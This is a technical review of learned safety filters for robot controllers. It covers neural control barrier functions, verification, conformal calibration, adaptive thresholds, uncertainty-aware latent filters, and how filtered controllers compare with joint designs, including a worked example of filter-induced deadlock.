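With positions as input, the choice of nominal controller made little difference to either neural CBF. With images, all three filters did worst with the PD controller. Under the iDBF, the PD controller collided in 80% of runs, compared with 10% to 14% for the imitating controllers. Under the conservative CBF, the imitating controllers never collided, but the PD controller collided in 4% of runs and reached the goal in only 58%. Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier violates the CBF condition for some states and actions, and the nominal controller determines which of these the filter encounters. The imitating controllers probably also stay closer to the recorded paths, where the barrier is most accurate.

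The image results come from only 50 runs per cell, and the standard deviations reach 19 percentage points. No collisions in 50 runs is weak evidence of safety, because a filter with a true collision rate of 6% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Without figures for the unfiltered PD controller, readers also cannot tell how much each filter helped it.

Tabbara and Sibai ran a second set of tests on Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. A cost of 1 corresponds to 20 steps above the limit. The table gives averages over five nominal controllers.

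| | No filter | Neural CBF | Conservative CBF | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Swimmer, reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hopper, cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |
| Hopper, reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A learned filter can make a controller less safe than it was without one. The plain neural CBF did so on Swimmer, and the iDBF did so on both Swimmer and Hopper. The conservative CBF lowered the average cost on both robots, but one of the five controllers still had a cost above 1 with it, at 1.40 on Swimmer and 1.16 on Hopper. These figures may make the filters look safer than they are, since Tabbara and Sibai chose the best settings and training checkpoints.

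The experiments also included FISOR, a learned safe controller trained on recorded data. On Swimmer, FISOR had a cost of 0.01 and a reward of −0.08, while the conservative CBF, filtering a controller that imitates safe runs, had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45. Most of the advantage in reward came from the imitating controller, which had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43 with no filter.

Two further experiments suggest that the penalty needs careful design. When the penalty also raised the barrier at recorded states, as in conservative Q-learning, the imitating controllers collided in 34% and 24% of the image runs, about as often as with no filter. Labelling every state reached by a random action as unsafe was worse still, raising the average cost on Swimmer to more than 6.

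### Three kinds of safety claim

Tabbara and Sibai evaluate their method empirically and say it has no formal guarantee. Other methods come with proofs, but the proofs establish very different things.

| Claim | What it means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for every state | No start in the safe set leads to failure, whatever the nominal controller does | The real machine differs from the model, or fails in a way that the failure set omits |
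| Guarantee for a random start | A start drawn from a stated distribution leads to failure with at most a stated probability | Failures may cluster in some states, and the probability may not hold for other starts or controllers |
| Measured failure rate | A certain share of test runs failed | The sample may be small, and other conditions may give a different rate |

The false-safe rates in the third section belong in the last row, since they come from simulated runs.

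### Proving a network correct in every state

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) obtained a guarantee for every state by calculating the network's weights instead of training them. Their filter corrects a car's steering to keep the car's centre at least 4 metres from a fixed obstacle. They chose a barrier function simple enough that a range of safe steering angles depends only on the car's direction relative to the obstacle. A program checks that this range is never empty, then builds a network whose output is made of straight-line segments that stay inside it. The filter works with any controller and any start in the safe set, provided the car follows the *kinematic bicycle model*, a simplified model that ignores tyre slip.

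Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator with a more realistic car. A policy trained without obstacles hit an obstacle in 99.5% of runs without the filter and in 0.5% (one run in 200) with it. Two other policies had no collisions with the filter. A collision is possible only when the car's centre is within about 2.3 metres of the obstacle, so in the one failed run the car came at least 1.7 metres closer than the proof allows. They attribute this to the difference between the model and the simulated car.

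The proof also covers only the failure the designers specified. Steering away from an obstacle can take the car into the kerb. A policy trained with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for one trained without it.

Most useful filters are too complicated to build by hand, so researchers train a network and then try to verify it. A common tool is an SMT solver, a program that searches for a state that violates the CBF condition or proves that none exists. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), these solvers scale poorly to deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially, and most verification methods also assume that the system's equations are fully known.

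*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* replaces the exact search with bounds that are faster to compute. The program divides the state space into small regions (triangles for two state variables). In each region, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics. It uses these to calculate a lower bound on dh/dt + αh under the best available action. If that lower bound is at least zero throughout the region, the whole region passes. If the bounds prove a violation, the barrier is invalid. If they are too loose to decide, the program splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

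The rippled cart network would fail this check because no acceleration satisfies its condition in some states near the boundary. If a network passes, a CBF-QP has a solution at every state in the safe set, and the guarantee for exact barriers applies again.

The method verified all six networks in its tests on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. It took 1.7 seconds on one network, where an SMT solver took 635, and 5.8 seconds on another, where the solver took 1,820. The solver timed out on two others, including the largest, which had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. The method verified that network in 145 seconds.

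These networks are about as large as many that researchers use in filters, but none of the systems had more than four state variables, compared with 13 for the quadrotors in the third section. The hardest case took 36 minutes and more than three million regions.

Counterexamples found during verification can also guide training, as with the learned critic in the previous section. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that does this and also shrinks the learned safe set before verification to make the proof easier. The procedure first learns the dynamics and the safety function from data, so errors in these models are another reason the proof might not hold for the real machine.

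### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* needs only test runs, but it cannot give certainty about every state. Suppose engineers draw 99 starting states at random, run the fallback policy from each, and record how much the network overstated the smallest margin that occurred. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.03, the probability that the network overstates the margin by more than 0.03 for a new start from the same distribution is at most 5%.

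In general, let N be the number of calibration runs and δ the permitted error rate. The threshold q is the ⌈(1 − δ)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the guarantee is

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

The calibration runs and the new run must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The method needs no other assumption about the network or the dynamics.

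This probability is only an average over new starts and possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true error rate for a particular calibration set will typically differ from 5% by about two percentage points. The errors may also all occur in one small region of the state space, where the network is nearly always wrong.

When a filter accepts only states with a value above 0.03, at most 5% of all starts are accepted and then fail. But if the filter accepts only half of all starts, up to 10% of the accepted ones may fail. Engineers who want a 5% limit for accepted starts have to draw the calibration starts from the accepted set.

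The example also tests only the fallback policy. In use, a nominal controller runs part of the time, and changing the threshold changes which states the machine visits. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore applies conformal prediction twice, first to set the threshold for switching to the fallback and then to check the safety of the whole system with that threshold. A different nominal controller would change the visited states, so it would need its own check.

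*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain a future trajectory with the guaranteed probability and still be far from the full set of states the machine could reach.

Calibration can also make a filter needlessly strict. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies filters that infer another agent's behaviour during operation, such as where a pedestrian is heading. Standard calibration counts a rare wrong inference as an error of the filter and tightens the threshold to compensate. In a simulation with a vehicle and a pedestrian, separating inference errors from filter errors allowed a much more permissive filter to pass the test.

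### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Successive states in one run depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. *Adaptive conformal inference* does not require exchangeability because it corrects the threshold after each mistake. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this method to a switching filter with a learned safety critic.

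One step after the critic evaluates an action, the filter calculates a new value from the resulting state and records how much the critic overestimated the action's value. It subtracts a high quantile of these past errors from the critic's value for the next action and switches to the fallback if the result is too low.

An error allowance determines which quantile the filter uses, and a smaller allowance makes the filter stricter. In the car experiment below, the allowance falls by 0.04 when the latest error exceeds the quantile and rises by 0.01 when it does not. Four rises cancel one fall, so over a long run about one step in five exceeds the quantile, which matches the chosen target of δ = 0.2. After T steps, the share of such steps differs from δ by at most

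(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + λ)/(Tλ)

where δ₁ is the initial allowance and λ is the adjustment rate, here 0.05. If δ₁ is 0.2, the difference is at most 2.8 percentage points after 600 steps. After 20 steps the formula gives 85 points, which is no guarantee at all.

The bound holds even if the dynamics change during the run, but it concerns the network's own estimates. If the critic gives a high value to a doomed state both before and after a step, the filter records no error. Even with a perfect critic, a target of 0.2 would allow more than 100 errors in 600 steps, and a single error may be enough to cause a crash. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee and do not claim that the fallback policy is safe.

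They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had an overhead view of its surroundings and had to avoid two obstacles. In some runs they randomly disturbed the speed, the steering or both, although the filter had been trained without these disturbances. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

| Conditions | Nominal controller alone | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
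|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal five times in every run, with or without a filter. A second test used CarGoal, a harder task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, in which a car uses camera images to drive to a series of goals. The fixed threshold led to 140 unsafe steps per 1,000, and the adaptive one to 54 with δ = 0.5 and 20 with δ = 0.1. Both filters also reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 with the nominal controller alone to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one at δ = 0.1.

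In both tests, a step counts as unsafe when the learned safety value is too low. Huriot and colleagues do not report how often the cars hit obstacles, so the network used to measure safety is the same one that runs the filter. The adaptive filter kept the learned value higher in the experiments, but how much this reduces collisions depends on how accurate the network is.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

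A filter that relies on a learned world model can misjudge danger when the model predicts an impossible future. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car heading into a forbidden area that never appeared in the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter trained inside the model does not steer the car away.

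Their method, UNISafe, extends the latent filter for camera images described in the previous section. Like UPSi, it uses the disagreement between several prediction networks, corrected for random noise, as a measure of uncertainty, u. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ is the learned margin for visible failures, z the latent state, ε the uncertainty threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. The reachability analysis then proceeds as in the earlier filter.

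Seo and colleagues choose the threshold ε by conformal calibration on whole recorded runs. With a chosen probability, at most a chosen share of the steps in a new run will exceed ε, provided the run comes from the same distribution as the training data. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect any given share of unfamiliar ones or put an upper bound on the failure rate.

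In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area. The filter still classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe states correctly. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, the filter classified only 43% of unsafe states correctly. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 instead gave 96% for unsafe states, but reduced the figure for safe states to 85%.

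In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without the noise correction | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

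Treating uncertain predictions as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the earlier latent filter, but one attempt in five still failed, and the filter intervened five times as often. Huriot and colleagues object that this approach can keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

Seo and colleagues had a real robot playing Jenga replay 50 command sequences that had previously brought the tower down. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the latent filter that did not account for uncertainty.

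Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the whole filter. They assume the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. Predictions can also be wrong in situations the method classifies as familiar. The M&M's bags in the previous section may be an example, because all the prediction networks could make the same wrong prediction about how a bag will move.

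## Why are filtered controllers used as baselines, and what do the comparisons show?

A filter can prevent every failure and still be a poor choice if it leaves the machine barely able to do its task. Researchers who use a filtered controller as a baseline therefore record both failures and task performance.

### Reasons for the choice

A filter can work with almost any controller, so researchers can measure its effect by running the same controller with and without it. In a transport task in *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter and 80.2% were safe with a filter that kept learning during operation. A filter trained in advance and then left unchanged lowered the share of safe runs to 18.2%, which readers can recognize as harm only by comparing it with the unfiltered runs.

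*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed and keep its whole body out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. A hand-designed CBF filter corrected the speed commands that the walking policy received. The FAITH method is a policy trained together with a learned filter. Each row of the table covers 4,096 runs.

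| Controller | Safe runs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy alone | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| With CBF filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| With CBF filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| With CBF filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| With CBF filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH's advantage depends on the gain of the filter it is compared with. It earned 13% more reward than the filter with a gain of 0, at the same level of safety. It earned almost the same reward as the filter with a gain of 1, but had about 2 unsafe runs instead of 12. In a harder task, where a push at the start could knock the robot towards the protected area, FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs and the filter with a gain of 0 in 84.52%, but this small difference could be chance. FAITH earned 31% less reward there because it let the robot fall over, away from the protected area, when it could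 not keep both its balance and its distance.

Filtered controllers also represent designs that put safety first. Constrained reinforcement learning limits only the average cost, and a planner with a penalty for collisions will risk one if the gain is large enough. A filter corrects any action it classifies as unsafe, regardless of the effect on the task. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) groups its baselines the same way, into penalty-based methods and filters. *V-OCBF* (2025) reports a similar contrast for controllers trained on recorded data. Imitation policies with a neural CBF-QP were much safer than reinforcement learning policies without one, although the older neural CBFs did much worse on systems with many state variables.

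Finally, a filtered controller is the modular alternative to learning the task and safety together. Engineers can build its two parts separately and replace one without retraining the other. A joint method lacks this convenience, so it should perform better to justify its use. But the modular design may not have to reduce performance. Oh and colleagues found that policies trained with a filter in place performed at least as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. This finding may weaken the usual argument for joint learning, which is that a filter makes the smallest correction at each moment without accounting for how it affects the rest of the task.

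### A controller with a cost budget

Tayal and colleagues compare a learned safe controller with both groups of baselines on three tasks. Their controller should make the total cost of a run as small as possible without ever entering the failure set:

minimise ∫ ℓ(x(s)) ds + φ(x(T)), for times s from t to T
subject to g(x(s)) ≥ 0 at every time s

Here ℓ is the cost per second, φ the cost of the final state, T the deadline and g the safety margin. This is a *state-constrained optimal control problem*. The constraint must hold on every run, not just on average. It makes the problem hard to solve directly, because the lowest possible cost becomes infinite in any state where failure is unavoidable.

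An *epigraph* reformulation avoids the infinite values. (The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph.) It gives the machine a cost budget, z, and defines a function that is positive when the machine can finish safely with some of the budget left:

W(t, x, z) = max over controls of min{ z − total cost, smallest g during the run }

The lowest safe cost is the smallest budget for which W is not negative.

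Suppose a boat has three routes to an island. The table's last three columns give the smaller of the unspent budget and the safety margin.

| Route | Cost | Smallest margin | z = 6 | z = 7 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips a boulder | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Short detour | 7 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Long detour | 9 | 0.5 | −3 | −2 | 0.5 |

W is the largest number in each column. With a budget of 6, W is −0.1, so no safe route is within budget, and a controller that maximised W would clip the boulder. With a budget of 7, W is 0 and the controller takes the short detour. With a budget of 10, it takes the long detour, which is safer than necessary and uses more of the budget. The controller therefore uses binary search to find the smallest budget that allows a safe route.

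During a run, the remaining budget falls at the rate ℓ(x), so Tayal and colleagues treat z as one more state variable. W then satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation from the third section, without disturbances and with a new deadline condition and Hamiltonian:

W(T, x, z) = min{ z − φ(x), g(x) }
H = max over u of ∇W·(f(x, u), −ℓ(x))

Here ∇W includes the slope with respect to z. A grid would need an extra axis for the budget, but a network only needs an extra input. Tayal and colleagues train the network as in DeepReach. For the boat task below, they also solved the equation on a grid. The network's cost estimates were typically off by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 14.76, and training took 122 minutes, while the grid solution took 390.

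They then calibrated the network with 300,000 random states that it classified as safe. This guaranteed that at least 99.9% of accepted random starts are safe in the boat task and in a task with five agents, and at least 99% in a pursuit task, with a chance of less than one in ten billion that the calibration was misleading. To reach these levels, they had to raise the threshold for W from 0 to 0.04 in the pursuit task and to 0.09 in the five-agent task.

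### Three tasks and their results

The boat's state is its two coordinates on a river. It must reach an island within two seconds and avoid two boulders. In midstream the current is twice as fast as the boat's top speed, so the boat has to start steering around a boulder early.

The pursuit task has eight state variables and lasts one second. A vehicle that controls its acceleration and turning rate follows a moving target among five round obstacles. The last task has 20 state variables and lasts two seconds. Five agents must reach their own goals and keep a minimum distance from each other. In all three tasks, the cost is based on the distance to the goal or target.

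One baseline uses MPPI, the sampling method that supplied training labels in the third section, as a complete controller. At each decision, it averages 8,000 action sequences, each 20 steps long, and penalizes those that enter the failure set. Another baseline passes MPPI's action through a CBF-QP.

The third is a constrained form of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Tayal and colleagues describe it as a Lagrangian method, which normally adjusts the weight on safety during training, but the reward they list has a fixed penalty of 100 for a violation and a bonus of 100 for being close to the goal.

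Each table cell gives the extra cost compared with the budget-based controller, then the share of safe runs. The budget-based controller was safe in every test run.

| Task | MPPI | MPPI with a filter | Constrained soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 32.67% / 89% | 50.72% / 100% | 7.5% / 76% |
| Pursuit | 18% / 72% | 42% / 100% | 101% / 66% |
| Five agents | 148% / 90% | 192% / 100% | 164% / below 100% |

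Filtered MPPI was the only baseline with no failures, but it had the highest cost of the baselines in the boat and five-agent tasks. Tayal and colleagues conclude that their method balances safety and performance, while each baseline gives up at least one.

### How much of the extra cost comes from the filter?

Much of the filtered controller's extra cost over the budget-based controller comes from MPPI itself. If the budget-based controller's cost in the boat task is set at 100, MPPI costs about 133 without the filter and 151 with it, so the filter added about 14% to MPPI's own cost. It added about 20% in the pursuit task and 18% in the five-agent task. Unfiltered MPPI accounts for 64% of the extra cost in the boat task, 43% in the pursuit task and 77% in the five-agent task.

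In the five-agent task, Tayal and colleagues attribute MPPI's high cost to its limited search, which finds only locally good plans and leaves agents blocking each other. A filter that makes small corrections cannot repair such a plan. The researchers also used the same MPPI settings for all three tasks, so better settings might have lowered the cost of both versions.

The percentages for the filter are approximate because the costs cover safe runs only. Unfiltered MPPI's average leaves out the runs in which it crashed, which were probably among the hardest, while filtered MPPI's average includes all runs. If both versions started from the same states and the filter added no cost in the 72% of pursuit runs that MPPI completed safely by itself, the filtered average would still be 42% above the budget-based controller's as long as the other 28% had about twice that controller's average cost,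 which is plausible. Under the same assumptions, the remaining runs would need to have three times the budget-based controller's average cost in the boat task and almost seven times in the five-agent task. The choice of runs might explain the apparent increase in cost from the filter in the pursuit task, but probably not in the other two.

The filters also differed between tasks. The boat and the five agents had a neural CBF, while the pursuing vehicle had a *collision cone* CBF, a hand-designed formula that keeps the vehicle's velocity from pointing in directions that lead to an obstacle. The discussion of the pursuit results nevertheless calls this filter neural. A collision cone can forbid a heading even when the vehicle has plenty of room to brake, so its 20% is weak evidence of how much a good learned filter would reduce performance.

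Tayal and colleagues do not list the neural CBF's training settings or its gain, although the gain alone changed the reward by 13% in the humanoid test. Their comparison of computing times also counts no advance training for the MPPI-based methods, even though a neural CBF has to be trained. They note that the CBF-based controllers sometimes exceeded the machine's action limits, which suggests some of the filters did not account for those limits properly.

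The two designs also have to meet different safety requirements. The budget-based controller must avoid failure only until a deadline one or two seconds away, whereas a valid barrier function keeps the machine in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Just before the deadline, the budget-based controller can head straight for an obstacle it would hit a moment later, while a filter would already be slowing the vehicle. This may explain part of the budget-based controller's lower cost. Tayal and colleagues also ran the pursuit controller for six seconds by repeatedly planning one second ahead. It stayed safe in the examples they show, but they give no failure rate or cost for this longer test.

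### Filtering the plans as well as the action

*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus et al., 2025) compares controllers that are more alike. Its baselines all use MPPI, and its main filter is a switching filter whose safety value function is computed on a grid rather than learned. One baseline filters only MPPI's final action. DualGuard MPPI also filters every sampled sequence as it is simulated, so MPPI averages only safe sequences. The final action still needs filtering because the average of a safe swerve to the left and a safe swerve to the right can lead straight into the obstacle.

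In one test, a simulated car with a fixed speed of 2 m/s had 20 seconds to cross a 10-metre square containing 40 obstacles. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 runs.

| Sequences per decision | Controller | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MPPI | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| | MPPI with filtered final action | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| | DualGuard MPPI | 99 | 1 | 0 |
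| 60 | MPPI | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| | MPPI with filtered final action | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| | DualGuard MPPI | 96 | 4 | 0 |

With 1,000 sequences, filtering the final action eliminated 50 collisions, while successful runs rose by 31 and timeouts by 19. DualGuard MPPI, which also uses the same safety function during sampling, eliminated nearly all of the timeouts. It is still a modular design, with a planner and a separate safety function, so a baseline that filters only the final action does not show the best that a modular design can do.

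Borquez and colleagues calculate relative costs only from runs in which every method succeeded. With 1,000 sequences, plain MPPI's cost in these runs was 34% higher than DualGuard MPPI's, and the cost of MPPI with a filtered final action was 35% higher. Filtering added almost nothing to the cost, probably because the filter rarely had to intervene in runs that plain MPPI could complete. With 60 sequences, all three controllers had about the same cost, but that comparison includes at most 11 runs.

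Filtering raised the trajectory cost much more on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and random errors in its actions. Plain MPPI reached the goal in 14 of 100 runs and collided in the other 86. With a filtered final action, it reached the goal in 68 runs and never collided, while DualGuard MPPI reached the goal in 75. In the few runs where all methods succeeded, however, the cost with a filtered final action was about 2.5 times that of plain MPPI, and DualGuard MPPI's cost was almost as high.

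On a real model car, plain MPPI left the track at a tight corner, while both filtered versions completed their laps. The version that filtered only the final action averaged 1.03 m/s, and its cost was 19% higher than that of DualGuard MPPI, which averaged 1.10 m/s. Filtering every sequence raised computing time from 1.7 to 2.5 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

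### One learned safety function in two roles

Using the same learned safety function in both designs gives a closer test of whether safety and performance should be optimised together. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot arm with 14 state variables that had to move a heavy load around an obstacle. A version of DeepReach, a neural network, estimates the safety value function. In one design, every plan has to end in a state where the network's value is at least 0.05. In the other, the planner doesn't use the network, and a CBF-QP uses it to correct the planner's action. In both designs, the planner also keeps each plan clear of the obstacle.

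The table gives the share of 100 simulated runs without a collision.

| Steps planned ahead | Planner alone | Planner with a filter | Network inside the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The filtered planner was at least as safe as the joint design at every length except the longest. The joint design kept the arm slightly closer to its target at the four shorter lengths, by 1% to 7% on average, but the differences between runs were much larger than that. The joint design also needed more computing time because its planner evaluates the network repeatedly as it improves each plan.

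The joint design also had its own type of failure. In 72 of its 83 failures across all lengths, the planner first failed to find a plan that satisfied the network's constraint while the arm was still in a state that the network classified as safe. According to Wang and colleagues, the learned value can change so sharply from state to state that the planner's solver has difficulty with it.

On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, the joint design was safe in eight of ten trials, the filtered planner in four and the planner alone in three. These results favour the joint design, but with so few trials, a gap as large as eight versus four would arise by chance about one time in six. Somil Bansal is an author of both this study and the one by Tayal and colleagues. The joint design's advantage is much smaller in this study, where the joint and filtered designs share a planner and a safety function.

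### Comparisons with weak nominal controllers or filters

*An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints* (Agboola, Tong and Inyang-Udoh, 2026) compares its controller with soft actor-critic on a simulated wheeled robot. It describes the baseline as soft actor-critic with a CBF-QP that uses a higher-order CBF. This CBF-QP filter is hand-designed, not learned.

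Their own network predicts the *adjoint*, λ, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. At each step, the regulator solves

minimise uᵀRu + λᵀG(x)u
subject to the CBF constraints, with u within the machine's limits

where R sets the cost of each part of the action and G describes how the action affects the state. Completing the square shows that this is the same as finding the allowed action closest to −½R⁻¹Gᵀλ, with distances weighted by R. The regulator is therefore also a nominal controller with a CBF-QP, and the barrier functions are the same as the baseline's. The comparison mainly shows which nominal controller is better.

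Without obstacles, the regulator reached its target from all 100 random starts and soft actor-critic from only 30, even though the starts came from the region covered in training. The filter cannot have caused that gap, because there was nothing to avoid. The runs with obstacles all began from one state, from which both controllers had reached the target without obstacles. With two randomly placed obstacles, the regulator succeeded in 82 of 100 runs and soft actor-critic in 38. Success means only that the robot ended close enough to its target, and Agboola and colleagues do not report how often either controller hit an obstacle.

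Weak filters can distort a comparison too. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* introduces AutoSafe, which mixes a learned action with one from a safe controller:

action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action

The weight w rises from 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary, and the policy learns how early the rise should begin. One baseline is a switching filter that uses the same safe controller, and another is a CBF-QP. Both filters are derived from a model of the system rather than learned. All methods use their safety mechanism both during and after training.

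The table gives the reward, followed by the number of safety violations during training. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Cart with a pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Switching filter | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| CBF-QP | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
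| Constrained reinforcement learning | 475 / 99 | −193 / 24 | 0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

On the four-legged robot, the CBF-QP led to about nine times as many violations as using no filter. Its barrier functions were the distances to the safety limits. For the cart's position, this distance is 1 − p, which fails as a barrier for the reasons given in the second section. The gain was 0.5 in every task, and the optimisation often had no solution near the boundary. The paper says that more tuning might help but treats it as out of scope. The results are evidence against this particular CBF-QP, but they don't show that a well-designed one would perform poorly.

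The switching filter is a stronger baseline, and the paper also gives its results for several switching thresholds. The next table shows the highest reward each method earned at any threshold with no violations.

| Task | Switching filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 431 | 478 |
| Blood glucose | −124 | −131 |
| Quadrotor | 23 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,970 | 2,015 |

With its best threshold, the switching filter did slightly better than AutoSafe at controlling blood glucose. On the four-legged robot, the two differed by 45, far less than the standard deviations of 427 and 758. AutoSafe did clearly better on the cart and far better on the quadrotor, where *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* attributes the switching filter's poor result to frequent, abrupt interventions that destabilised learning.

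## Why can a filter added after training make a controller perform badly?

A filter that keeps a machine safe does not guarantee that the machine will finish its task. If engineers train a controller without the filter and add it afterwards, the filter may make corrections that hurt performance later, stop the machine short of its goal, interact with the controller to cause oscillation, or block safe manoeuvres. A perfect filter never blocks a safe manoeuvre, but it can still cause the other problems.

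### The smallest correction can be an expensive one

A CBF-QP or a standard predictive filter makes the smallest change to the next action needed for safety, without considering how it affects the rest of the task. Suppose a delivery robot is on course to hit a parked van. Turning 10 degrees left would clear it, and so would turning 12 degrees right. The filter turns left because that is the smaller change, even if the left side leads into a fenced yard and a 100-metre detour.

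Zhang and colleagues call filters added after training myopic. They note that the controller that performs best without a filter may no longer be the best once a filter changes its actions. This may explain part of the extra cost of filtered MPPI in the previous section. Training the controller with the filter in place is one possible fix.

### How a filter can stop a robot for good

Suppose a robot moves on a flat floor and its controller sets its velocity u directly. A disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at the origin, and the goal is at (3, 0). The nominal velocity is the vector from the robot to the goal, so on an empty floor the robot would reach the goal from anywhere. The barrier function h = |x|² − 1, where x is the robot's position, is positive outside the disc.

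When the robot is at (−1, 0), the nominal velocity is (4, 0), which points straight into the disc. The gradient of h there is (−2, 0), and h itself is zero, so the CBF condition becomes

−2u₁ ≥ −α × 0, which means u₁ ≤ 0

The filter picks the velocity closest to (4, 0) whose first component is at most zero, which is (0, 0). The robot stays where it is, so the controller proposes the same velocity again and the filter returns the same result. Moving up or down along the disc's edge would be safe, but a velocity such as (0, 1) is further from (4, 0) than (0, 0) is. Control engineers call such a stopping point an *undesired equilibrium*.

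The robot also gets stuck if it starts further left on the same line, with the filter slowing it as it approaches the disc. At (−2, 0) with α = 1, for example, the controller commands 5 m/s and the filter reduces this to 0.75 m/s.

A small displacement along the edge breaks this deadlock. If the robot is at the disc's edge but 1 centimetre off the line, the nominal velocity has a component of about 3 cm/s along the edge. The robot slides away from the line, speeds up and reaches the top of the disc in about 1.8 seconds.

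A different controller can make the deadlock stable. Suppose it corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as forward errors, so the nominal velocity is (3 − x₁, −5x₂). On an empty floor, this controller also reaches the goal from anywhere. But at the disc, it pulls the robot back towards the line. A robot on the left edge and less than 66 centimetres from the line slides to (−1, 0) and stays there, even if nudged. Any factor above four creates such a trap, although its width varies with the factor.

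Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the exact condition for these stopping points in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. For a robot like this one, they are the points on the obstacle's edge where the nominal velocity points into the obstacle at right angles to the edge. The gain α does not appear in the condition, so changing α does not move the stopping points. It also does not affect whether a nudge can free the robot.

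Mestres and colleagues also find that a single bounded obstacle in a plane always produces an odd number of stopping points, with one more unstable point than stable ones. The first controller above has one stopping point, which is unstable. The second has a stable one at (−1, 0) and two unstable ones at (−0.75, ±0.66). Because the number is always odd, no nominal controller can avoid stopping points, and the best result is a single unstable one.

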